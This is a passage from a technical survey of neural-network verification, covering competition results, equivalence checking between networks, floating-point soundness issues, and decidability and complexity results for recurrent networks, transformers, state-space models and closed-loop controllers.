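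The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The tool settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, where some specifications let only a single pixel vary, but it failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with under 80,000 parameters. The way a network is written also matters. For the set ReluSplitter, a program rewrote networks to compute the same function with more units that can switch between active and inactive. The two best tools still settled all 120 problems, while the tool that never splits settled 43 per cent.

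NP-hardness also doesn't make every large instance hard. Four tools settled every problem in one set of logical formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in Bollig's proof. By contrast, α,β-CROWN settled only 63 per cent of 60 problems that Kaulen had chosen for their difficulty. The problems concerned six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. In a larger trial with the same classifiers, the tool ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

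These figures count every answer that nobody refuted, so some of the counted answers may be wrong. If one tool reports a proof and another a violation, the second has to produce a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks because no tool found a counterexample. But ACT received penalties for ten answers on other sets. The winner received one penalty, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

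### Comparing two networks

Engineers often replace a network with a smaller or less precise version that runs faster, and then need to know whether the two behave alike. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* if their outputs differ by at most ε on every allowed input. They are *top-1 equivalent* if they give the highest score to the same option on every such input. Top-1 equivalence is enough if the controller just takes the action with the highest score.

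One way to check this is to join the networks into a single one that computes the difference of their outputs, as *SimCert* (2026) explains. Any verifier can then bound this difference, but the bounds tend to be loose. For example, let the original be ReLU(x) and the copy ReLU(1.01x), with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each on its own shows that the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1.01, which only proves that they differ by at most 1.01. But the inputs to the two ReLUs, x and 1.01x, never differ by more than 0.01, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01.

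Differential verification carries such bounds on the difference through all the layers. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) does this with zonotopes, which describe a set of values by a centre and a list of directions in which the values can vary. It uses one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. All three depend on the same variables, which preserves the relation between the two networks' values. If the bounds are too loose, the method splits the input set. The bounds on the difference are enough to check ε-equivalence. Top-1 equivalence also depends on the order of the outputs, and checking it requires a linear program.

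The same idea can compare two copies of one network on different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses it to check whether, anywhere in the input space, a small change to the input can change the result. The paper attributes the method's advantage to avoiding the errors that accumulate when each copy has its own bounds.

Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property of two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) introduces a format in which a specification can name several networks and declare two of them equal or isomorphic (their units correspond one to one). The 2026 competition included a set of 50 problems in this format called "isomorphic ACAS Xu". α,β-CROWN settled all 50, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for 4, and the next three tools settled 80, 76 and 64 per cent. The exact property was still undocumented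 when the results appeared, so these numbers give only a rough idea of how well tools compare pairs of networks.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU, such as tanh or the sigmoid σ, two S-shaped curves built from the exponential function. Such a network has no finite list of linear pieces. We can still describe it by a formula, since y = tanh(z) holds exactly when

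y(e²ᶻ + 1) = e²ᶻ − 1.

Verifying the network then means deciding whether a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function is true. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all such statements, and Bollig's 2026 notes still list the question as open. In the 1990s, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a central open problem in number theory, is true.

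One might hope that networks are easier than arithmetic in general. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that they are not, at least if a specification may combine ReLU, σ, tanh and the function ln(1 + max(0, z)). Verification for these networks is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is. The proof recovers logarithms from the network's units. For r between 0 and 1,

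ln r = σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + ln(1 + r),

and a specification can express σ⁻¹(r) by asking for the input on which a sigmoid unit outputs r. Reading a logarithm backwards gives the exponential function, and adding logarithms gives multiplication. Simpler networks can escape the problem. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

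Exact ties cause the difficulty. Suppose a network's output must stay below a limit c on a bounded set of inputs, and let m be the largest output. By computing m to more and more digits, we eventually find out whether it is below or above c, unless the two are equal. We saw the same problem with the joint spectral radius, which an algorithm can approximate but cannot compare exactly with 1.

Solvers avoid ties by allowing a small tolerance δ. They either prove the specification or report that the network violates it when all the constraints are loosened by δ. If both are true, either answer is acceptable. For the crude car with δ = 0.01, the solver either proves that p + 0.5v > 0 always holds or finds a case in which p + 0.5v is at most 0.01. The second answer may be a false alarm, but a controller with a margin of only a centimetre probably needs more training anyway. *Verisig* explains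 that this version of the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth.

The tools in the competition enclose smooth curves between straight lines, as they do with ReLU, and split the interval where the lines are too far apart. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 power-grid problems, whose networks include sigmoids, sines and cosines.

### Rounding errors

All these proofs concern exact real numbers, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to this number and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A network that amplifies such differences can behave well on one machine and badly on another that performs the operations in a different order.

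*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. The networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* detect the order and precision of a machine's operations. Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding errors and correctly bounds a network's output in exact arithmetic, the deployed network's output can lie outside that bound.

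The competition ran into a mild form of this problem. Its organisers recompute every counterexample on a fixed software version, and they give credit even if the output misses a violation by up to 0.0001. In a set of 50 problems about an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. So on at least one problem, α,β-CROWN received full credit for proving the property and Vibecheck received full credit for refuting it.

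Verification remains decidable with rounding, because once we fix the precision and the order of the operations, the network is a Boolean circuit with finitely many inputs. But five 32-bit inputs allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, and an exact description of every rounding step is much more complicated than four inequalities per unit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight verifiers for ordinary software did on 912 such tasks. The one with the most correct answers got 375 right and 69 wrong. Another made no mistakes but settled only 162, and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

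Leaving a margin takes less work. If a proof shows that the exact network stays within 0.04 of its reference, and rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, then the deployed network stays within 0.041, which meets a tolerance of 0.05. The bound on rounding has to hold for every order of operations that the machine might use. For a network with weights as large as 16,777,216, this bound would be so large that the attempt to prove the network safe would fail, but it would not produce a false proof.

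## Controllers with memory and inputs of any length

A recurrent network is a neural network with a memory. At each step it reads one observation and computes the new values of its units from that observation and their old values. A feed-forward ReLU network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive units, so an algorithm can check it. A recurrent network also has finitely many patterns per step, but it can run for any number of steps. If its units hold exact fractions, it can run any program, and no algorithm can decide whether two such networks are equivalent.

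### A stack in a single number

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 how a recurrent network can imitate a Turing machine. They store a whole stack of bits in one unit. A stack is a list that one can change only at the top, by adding an entry (a push) or removing one (a pop). The bit 0 becomes the digit 1, the bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits form a fraction in base 4 that starts with the top entry. The stack "1, 0", with the 1 on top, is the number

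3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16,

and the empty stack is 0.

The operations need only additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and a function sat(z) that equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range, and 1 above it. Two ReLU units compute it, because sat(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Let s be the number that encodes the stack.

- To push a bit b, the network replaces s with s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Pushing 0 onto 13/16 gives 29/64, the number for "0, 1, 0".
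- To read the top bit, it computes sat(4s − 2). For 13/16 the value in brackets is 5/4, so the result is 1. For 29/64 it is −3/16, so the result is 0.
- To pop the top bit b, it replaces s with 4s − (2b + 1). Popping the 1 from 13/16 leaves 1/4, the number for "0".
- To test whether the stack is empty, it computes sat(4s), which is 0 for the empty stack and 1 for every other.

The top bit can be read from s because a gap separates the values of s with 0 on top from those with 1 on top. With 0 on top, s lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and with 1 on top it is at least 3/4. Ordinary binary fractions leave no such gap. A 1 followed by zeros would be 1/2, and a 0 followed by many ones would be just below 1/2, so no fixed set of weights could tell the two apart for stacks of every height.

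Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. The network moves the head by popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. The proof of the Novikov–Boone theorem divided the tape in the same way, into a pair of whole numbers (u, v). The network's weights carry out each machine step, which conjugation by a stable letter did in that proof. Further units record the machine's state as zeros and ones and select the right operation. If x lies between 0 and 1 and b is a bit, ReLU(x + b − 1) equals x when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), one design with 886 units can simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per network step.

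### The precision a stack needs

Each stack entry takes two binary digits, so a stack of n entries needs 2n digits after the point. For example, 13/16 is 0.1101 in binary, which holds two entries. The common 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 significant digits, enough for any stack of 26 entries. If the stack grows much taller, rounding destroys the entries at the bottom, and a program that needs them no longer runs correctly.

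No fixed precision is enough for all stacks, so a network with fixed precision cannot simulate every Turing machine this way. No other method would work either, because a network with D units of k bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ possible memory contents. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, conclude that a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states can replace such a network. Equivalence is then decidable, as it is for the transducers that generate automaton groups. But for a network with 64 units of 16 bits each, that automaton has 2¹⁰²⁴ states.

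### Comparing recurrent networks

Chen and colleagues study networks that read a string letter by letter and, after each letter, output a probability for every next letter and for the end of the string. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, and two networks are equivalent if they give every string the same probability. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether two networks are equivalent for ReLU networks with one recurrent layer, rational weights and exact arithmetic. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often output probabilities for their actions in the same way that these networks do for letters.

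For a given Turing machine M, the construction uses a network that has a one-letter alphabet, a, and simulates M on an empty tape. Two of its units hold equal values at every step except the one at which M halts, when the first exceeds the second by 1. The network gives the letter a the score 0 and gives the end of the string the difference between the two units. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum. As long as M runs, both scores are 0 and both probabilities are 1/2. At the step at which M halts, the probabilities are about 0.27 for the letter and 0.73 for the end. A second network has no memory and always gives each outcome probability 1/2. The two networks are equivalent exactly when M never halts.

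Only the length of the input matters here, so the difficulty comes entirely from the memory and the unlimited running time. M can also be a program that searches for a derivation of w = 1 in a group with an undecidable word problem. The two networks are then equivalent exactly when w is not the identity. The word problem therefore reduces to equivalence checking for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic. The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether a network could produce the same outputs with fewer units.

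People often try to understand a trained network by extracting a finite automaton from it, and they then need to know whether the two match. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that this is also undecidable for the same class of networks and deterministic probabilistic automata. It is undecidable even if the automaton has only one state, in which it writes an *a* with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops, exactly as the network without memory does.

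Comparing the two only on strings of at most m letters is decidable, since one can try them all. But Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this problem is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. The proof depends on writing m in binary. A limit of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but for some machines, no way of finding out whether they halt within a million steps is much faster than running them.

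Allowing a tolerance helps in one case, when the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 for both the network and the automaton. Suppose we ask whether the two models' probabilities for any string differ by more than 0.01. An algorithm can check the strings one by one until it finds such a difference or until the checked strings account for at least 99 per cent of the probability in both models. In the second case, each remaining string has a probability of at most 0.01 in both models, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than that.

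This is a weak guarantee for a controller. With the one-state automaton, the seven shortest strings account for more than 99 per cent of the probability, so the network may do anything on the rest. The method also requires the network's probabilities to add up to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether they do, and show that training does not ensure it by describing a two-layer network at which training stops even though the probabilities add up to less than 1.

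### Transformers

A transformer processes the whole sequence at once instead of updating a memory step by step, so a transformer controller would receive the entire history of observations. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a score between each position and every other position, then averages the other positions' contents, weighted by those scores. A small ReLU network then processes the result at each position.

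The usual question in this field is whether a transformer accepts any input, meaning that its final output is positive for some input. Verification questions take this form if acceptance stands for a violation. For example, one can add units to a braking controller so that it accepts exactly those histories that end with an obstacle nearby and the brakes off. The controller meets this specification if it accepts no input.

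Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) that the question is undecidable. Their transformers receive a list of tiles, row by row, and use attention to look up each tile's neighbours and check that they fit. No algorithm can decide whether a given set of tiles allows a complete arrangement. The proof relies on an elaborate encoding of each item's position in the sequence.

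Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, need only two layers of attention and no position code. They start from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this. Each unknown in the equation becomes a letter, and the number of times that letter occurs in the input is the unknown's value.

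To see how a transformer multiplies, take the equation xy = z and an input with two a's, three b's, six c's and an end marker, 12 positions in all. The first layer averages over all positions to compute the share of a's, 2/12. A ReLU unit keeps this number at the three positions with a b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The second layer averages again and gets 3/12 × 2/12 = 6/144. In the same way, the transformer multiplies the share of c's, 6/12, by the share of the end marker, 1/12, and gets 6/144. The two results agree because 2 × 3 = 6, so the input encodes a solution. The proof does not work with one layer, but two are enough for every polynomial equation, because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of equations in which no term multiplies more than two unknowns.

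The proof allows any weights, but training can also produce networks that count this way, at least approximately. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained transformers to recognise strings in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. They correctly classified 99 per cent of test strings of up to 500 letters, the lengths used in training, and 94 to 97 per cent of strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. The undecidability proof, however, requires exact results at every length.

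### How much precision must be fixed

The fractions in the example have the denominator 12², and for an input of n letters the denominator is (n + 1)². The number of bits needed to store each fraction exactly grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million letters, it is about 40 bits. Verification is therefore still undecidable for transformers with this "log-precision".

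Fixing the precision in only part of the network doesn't make the problem decidable either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. No algorithm can decide whether a two-layer transformer of this kind accepts at least one input. The proof again starts from Hilbert's tenth problem.

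Yang and colleagues study how long test inputs must be to establish that two transformers are equivalent. If equivalence is undecidable, no computable function of the transformers' size bounds the length of the shortest input on which two inequivalent ones differ, for the same reason that none bounds the length of certificates in an undecidable word problem. If the precision inside attention is also fixed, such a bound exists and is at most exponential in the size of the transformer. Success on short inputs can be misleading in practice too. Yang and colleagues mention language models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters that had been trained to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

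Even with a fixed number of bits, the inputs needed to find a violation can be enormously long. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers whose attention picks out a single position, for example the most recent one among those with the highest score. Their inputs consist of numbered blocks such as 0000a#0001b#0010c#. At each block, the transformer uses attention to find the previous block and checks that the number has gone up by one. It can also find the most recent block with the same number, which lets it compare a symbol with the one in the same place in the previous row. With N-digit numbers, the transformer can check the record of a machine with 2ᴺ tape cells, and such a machine can run for a very long time. For every n, there is a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ letters. For n = 10 that is 2¹⁰²⁴ letters, and tests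 on shorter inputs would never find a violation.

### State-space models

A state-space model reads its input one item at a time, like a recurrent network, but updates its memory by a linear rule,

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where the current item determines the matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ. A feed-forward network turns hₜ into an output, which may be the input of another layer. Apart from the added vector, the memory is a switched linear system in which the observations choose the matrix. In time-invariant models the matrix is always the same. In diagonal models it may change, but its entries off the diagonal are zero.

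Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that both types are undecidable with exact arithmetic. They start from Minsky machines, which have finitely many states and two counters. At each step the machine adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or checks whether it is zero, which is enough to run any program. The model's input is a supposed record of a run. The first layer adds up the changes to each counter. The second layer recovers the machine's previous state with the rule hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ, which again uses base 4, and checks whether the step was allowed. The third layer counts the errors, and the model accepts if there are none and the record ends in the halting state.

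Without tests for zero, the counters would be easy to analyse, since additions commute. The tests, which the feed-forward network performs, make the problem undecidable. After n steps a counter is at most n, so log-precision is again enough for the proof.

If a model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number accepts at least one input, it accepts one with at most 2 to the power 2Ldb letters. In a longer input the memory's contents repeat, and one can remove the letters between the repeats, as with finite automata. With two layers, 16 numbers per layer and 8 bits per number, the limit is 2⁵¹² letters. An algorithm can still search for an accepted input letter by letter, as with series of transducers, storing only the memory's current contents, here 256 bits, and a count of the letters so far. Deciding whether a model accepts at least one input is therefore in PSPACE. For diagonal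 models with at least six bits per number it is PSPACE-complete, because these models can check any formula of a standard temporal logic on their input.

A similar argument, cutting out parts of the input, works for transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits. But attention can use any earlier position, so the obvious algorithm has to store the entire input, which may be exponentially long. This places the problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

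### What the results cover

The table collects these results. The first three rows concern equivalence, and the rest concern whether the network accepts any input. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and each of the classes NP, PSPACE, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE contains the ones before it. If inputs may have at most n letters, the complexity depends on whether running time is measured against n or against the number of digits in n, which is far smaller.

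| Architecture | Arithmetic | Input length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent ReLU network | exact | any | undecidable |
| Recurrent ReLU network and one-state automaton | exact | at most m, measured in digits | EXP-hard |
| Recurrent network | fixed | any | decidable |
| Transformer, two layers | exact or log-precision | any | undecidable |
| Transformer | any computable | at most n | NP-complete |
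| Transformer | any computable | at most n, measured in digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer with averaging attention, repeating position code | fixed | any | in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer with averaging attention, any position code | fixed | any | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with attention to single positions | fixed | any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| State-space model | exact or log-precision | any | undecidable |
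| State-space model | exact | at most n | NP-complete |
| Diagonal state-space model | exact | at most n, measured in digits | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Diagonal state-space model | fixed, at least six bits | any | PSPACE-complete |
| Time-invariant state-space model | fixed | any | in PSPACE |

Every undecidable row allows both inputs of any length and numbers whose precision grows with the input. Deployed networks compute with a fixed number of bits, and transformers also read a limited number of tokens, the pieces into which they divide their input. Sometimes the number of bits itself limits the input length. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer that uses r bits for positions can read at most 2ʳ tokens. Within this limit, r + 2 layers are enough for it to imitate any finite automaton, so a transformer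 with 20 bits and 22 layers can do this for about a million tokens.

Verifying a deployed network on its own is therefore decidable, but the limits have to apply to everything the controller uses. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange leave out transformers that write an output step by step and read it back, because these can run any program if their output is unlimited. Even a finite controller can be part of an undecidable problem if its environment is unbounded.

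Even when a verification problem is decidable, there can be too many cases to list. A controller that reads the last 100 distance measurements, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰. But an algorithm doesn't have to try them one by one. If a recurrent ReLU network runs for a fixed number of steps, it can be rewritten as a feed-forward network with a separate copy of its units for each step. A network with 64 units that runs for 100 steps becomes one with 6,400 ReLU units, which a branch-and-bound verifier can take as input. The hardness results describe the worst case, such as transformers built to check enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify.

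They also note that practical verifiers have made much more progress on feed-forward networks than on transformers. The tools in the 2026 competition had so much trouble with the vision transformers even though these were small and read images of a fixed size. For inputs of any length, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) verifies programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting letters and comparing the counts, instead of transformers themselves. Yang and colleagues' undecidability theorem also covers these programs, so no verifier for them can settle every case. The programs are meant as readable substitutes for transformers, and a proof about one carries over to a transformer only if the two are equivalent.

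## Controllers in a closed loop

A feed-forward ReLU network has no memory, and an algorithm can always check it against linear inequalities. But a network that controls something can store information in its environment by changing the environment's state and reading it at the next step. If the state consists of exact real numbers and there is no time limit, such a loop can run any program, so no algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it is safe.

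### The environment as a memory

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for a trivial environment, whose next state is the controller's output. Like the proof for state-space models, theirs starts from machines with two counters. The program of such a machine is a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is zero, jumps to a given line if a counter is zero, or stops the machine. The state of the environment is (ℓ, c, d), where ℓ is the current line and c and d are the counters. These three numbers could be the positions of three trolleys on endless rails, which the controller moves once a second.

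The network has to work out which line it is on. For line 3, the expression

a = ReLU(ℓ − 2) − 2·ReLU(ℓ − 3) + ReLU(ℓ − 4)

is 1 if ℓ = 3 and 0 at every other whole number. In a slightly simplified form, the network can carry out an instruction on line 3 as follows:

- To add 1 to c, it outputs c + a as the new value of c.
- To subtract 1 from c, it outputs ReLU(c − a), which stays at 0 if c is already 0.
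- To jump to line m if c is zero, it outputs ℓ + 1 + (m − 4)·ReLU(a − c) as the new line. On line 3, this is m if c = 0 and 4 otherwise.

With the program "0: add 1 to c; 1: jump to line 0 if d is zero; 2: stop", the loop starts at (0, 0, 0) and continues with (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. It never reaches line 2, because d stays at zero.

Now call a state unsafe if ℓ is the number of the line that stops the machine. The loop is then safe exactly when the machine runs forever. The machine can again be chosen to search for a derivation of w = 1, so the word problem reduces to the safety of controllers that have no memory.

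The network in the proof has only three inputs and three outputs, with six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop starts from a single state. With more state variables, one hidden layer is enough. Schilling and Zimmermann also encoded two-counter machines in systems controlled by decision trees, whose conditions have the form x ≤ 5, so replacing the network with a controller that people can read doesn't make the problem decidable.

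If the environment is piecewise linear too, a search still finds every violation. When linear inequalities describe the starting states, the possible states after each step form finitely many regions that linear inequalities also describe. An algorithm can compute these regions and check whether any contains an unsafe state. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to every environment that a finite automaton can describe by reading binary digits, including simple models of adaptive cruise control.

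### Four numbers between 0 and 1

The counters can grow without limit, which no real trolley could imitate. But limiting the range of the state doesn't help if its precision is unlimited, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. For every Turing machine, they construct a ReLU network N, with at most four units per layer, that simulates the machine. N turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. In a closed loop, N describes one whole step of the controller and environment together.

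The first number holds the tape to the left of the head, written in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, like the stacks in recurrent networks. The second holds the machine's state followed by the rest of the tape. The third holds intermediate results, and the fourth is a warning flag.

The flag is there because engineers usually check a whole box of starting states, and almost no number in a box consists only of the digits 1 and 3. The network cannot first turn the other numbers into valid codes. ReLU networks are continuous, and there are gaps between the valid codes, so a continuous function from a box to the valid codes has to be constant. Instead, the network checks each digit when the head reaches it. For a number x on the tape, let y = 4x and compute

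err(y) = ReLU(3 − y − ReLU(5 − 2y − ReLU(2 − y + ReLU(1 − y)))).

This error is zero if y lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, where the first digit of x is 1 or 3, and positive everywhere else. For x = 13/16, y is 3.25 and the error is 0. For x = 0.6, y is 2.4 and the error is 0.4. The flag stores the largest error so far, so once it is positive it never returns to zero. A state counts as unsafe only if the machine has reached its final state and the flag is still zero. An invalid digit that the head reaches therefore cannot cause a false alarm, and one that it never reaches does not affect the run.

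Finding a violation is NP-complete if one measures the time limit in steps, NEXP-complete if one measures it by the number of digits needed to write it down, and undecidable if there is no limit. The undecidability proof starts the loop from a single valid code, so it doesn't need the flag, and three units per layer are enough for the simulation itself. The flag makes the other two results hold for boxes of starting states.

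The construction is extremely sensitive to errors. Each move of the head multiplies one of the numbers by 4, along with any error in it. An error of one billionth grows to more than 1 within 15 moves. Any rounding or disturbance in the environment would ruin the simulation, though this doesn't prove that loops with disturbances are decidable. Bournez and colleagues believe that verification gets easier if the network never moves two states further apart, but they leave the question open.

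### Hybrid automata

Undecidability was familiar in control theory long before neural controllers. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes. In each mode, its real-valued variables change continuously according to a differential equation, and it can switch modes when some condition holds. With a thermostat, for example, the temperature rises while the heating is on and falls while it is off, and the heating might switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Thomas Henzinger and others for the theorem that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems.

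In such a system, the environment alone can cause undecidability. A loop with a ReLU network has a similar structure in discrete time, because each pattern of active and inactive units is a mode with its own linear rule. The newer proofs show that these modes are enough to cause undecidability even if the environment only stores numbers. Choosing a simple environment therefore does not make verification decidable if the network can be arbitrary.

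### Specifications with and without a time limit

Adding a time limit makes the problem decidable if everything is piecewise linear. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove this in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* for a wide class of systems, which can have several agents, each with a recurrent network and a partial view of the environment. The environment may have several possible next states.

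The specifications are formulas of linear temporal logic. They combine linear inequalities about the environment, such as p ≥ 1, using "and", "or", "not" and words for time such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is bounded if "next" is its only word for time. For example, "within two steps, p ≥ 1" is bounded because it means that p ≥ 1 holds now, at the next step or at the one after. "Eventually p ≥ 1" sets no limit on the number of steps, so it is not bounded.

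Bounded specifications are decidable (Theorem 1 of the paper). The algorithm introduces separate variables for the environment and the agents' memories at every step and links each step to the next with linear inequalities. It treats the ReLU units as in a feed-forward network, and a mixed-integer solver then decides whether any run violates the specification.

By Theorem 2, unbounded specifications are undecidable. The reduction in the appendix uses a single agent that sees the whole state and an environment that adopts the agent's action as its next state, so the recurrent network runs on its own output. Hosseini and colleagues cite a theorem of Chen and colleagues, by which no algorithm can decide whether the first component of the action, a₁, ever exceeds a given number c between 0 and 1. This is the specification "eventually a₁ > c". A single starting state gives only one run, which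 satisfies "eventually a₁ > c" exactly when it violates "always a₁ ≤ c". Safety specifications without a time limit are therefore undecidable as well.

A footnote rejects an earlier proof of the same result for agents without memory. That proof used ReLU units to build the floor function, which rounds a number down to a whole number. This is impossible because the floor function jumps and ReLU networks are continuous. The result is still correct because Schilling and Zimmermann's proof does not need a jump. Their network only has to give the right values at whole numbers, so an expression like a can rise and fall gradually between them.

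### Partial methods for unlimited time

Hosseini and colleagues offer three methods that settle some unbounded specifications and return "unknown" on others. One examines only the first k steps. It can refute an "always" specification by finding a violation, and it can confirm an "eventually" specification if every run reaches the goal within k steps. It can't confirm "always" or refute "eventually", because both depend on later steps.

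To refute "eventually", they search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, before reaching the goal. Such a run can repeat the loop forever. However, their printed algorithm can give wrong answers because it compares sets of states instead of single runs. It reports a lasso if some state is reachable after both t′ and t steps. Suppose a car starts between 0 and 5 metres from a wall and backs away by one metre per step, and the specification is that it eventually gets 10 metres away. After one step the car is between 1 and 6 metres from the wall. The two ranges overlap, so the algorithm would report a violation, although every run reaches 10 metres. A correct search must require that the *same* run visits a state twice, which a mixed-integer program can also express.

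The third method is to look for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the set satisfies a condition, the condition always holds.

### An output that is always zero

The paper illustrates the difference between quick bounds and exact answers with a small recurrent network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and its output z starts at 0. The network computes

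- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z).

The specification is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Interval bounds give 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, which is too high to prove the specification.

In fact z is always 0. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither value is positive. The interval bounds combine y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0, but y₁ is 1 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The exact mixed-integer program keeps this dependence between y₁ and y₂ and proves the specification.

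The quick bounds are still useful because they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The second unit is therefore always active, and the solver doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable for it. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. The example also shows how an invariant can replace a growing calculation. The interval bound rises by 1 at every step and soon becomes too loose to be useful, but y₁ − y₂ is never positive, so once z is 0, it stays 0.

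### Benchmarks and running times

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on standard reinforcement learning environments, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per question. They replaced the sines and cosines in these environments with piecewise-linear approximations, so their proofs apply to the approximations.

In the cart-pole task, a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. The specification requires the pole's angle and the cart's position to always stay within certain limits. The tool proved this for unlimited time for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, taking between 5 and 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. It refuted all four specifications for a network with a single layer of 16 units in under three seconds each. For a network with one layer of 32 units, it ran out of time on two of the four specifications and took over two hours on another.

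The specification limits the tilt of a simulated lunar lander after t steps. The lander's network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table gives the time in seconds for a limit of π/30, along with the times for two earlier methods.

| Steps | Unrolling into a feed-forward network (2019) | Mixed-integer program alone (2023) | With bounds and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
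| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The questions about the first three steps took almost no time because bounds alone settled them. The paper reports a speed-up of around an order of magnitude for larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps the new method is only about four times as fast as the mixed-integer program alone. In another test, two or four agents had to reach landmarks in at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

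### How far the tools reach

Most tools for closed loops enclose the reachable states in a simple shape, such as a box, and compute a new enclosure for each step. This lets them handle curved motion and longer periods, but the enclosures may grow too large for the tools to prove anything.

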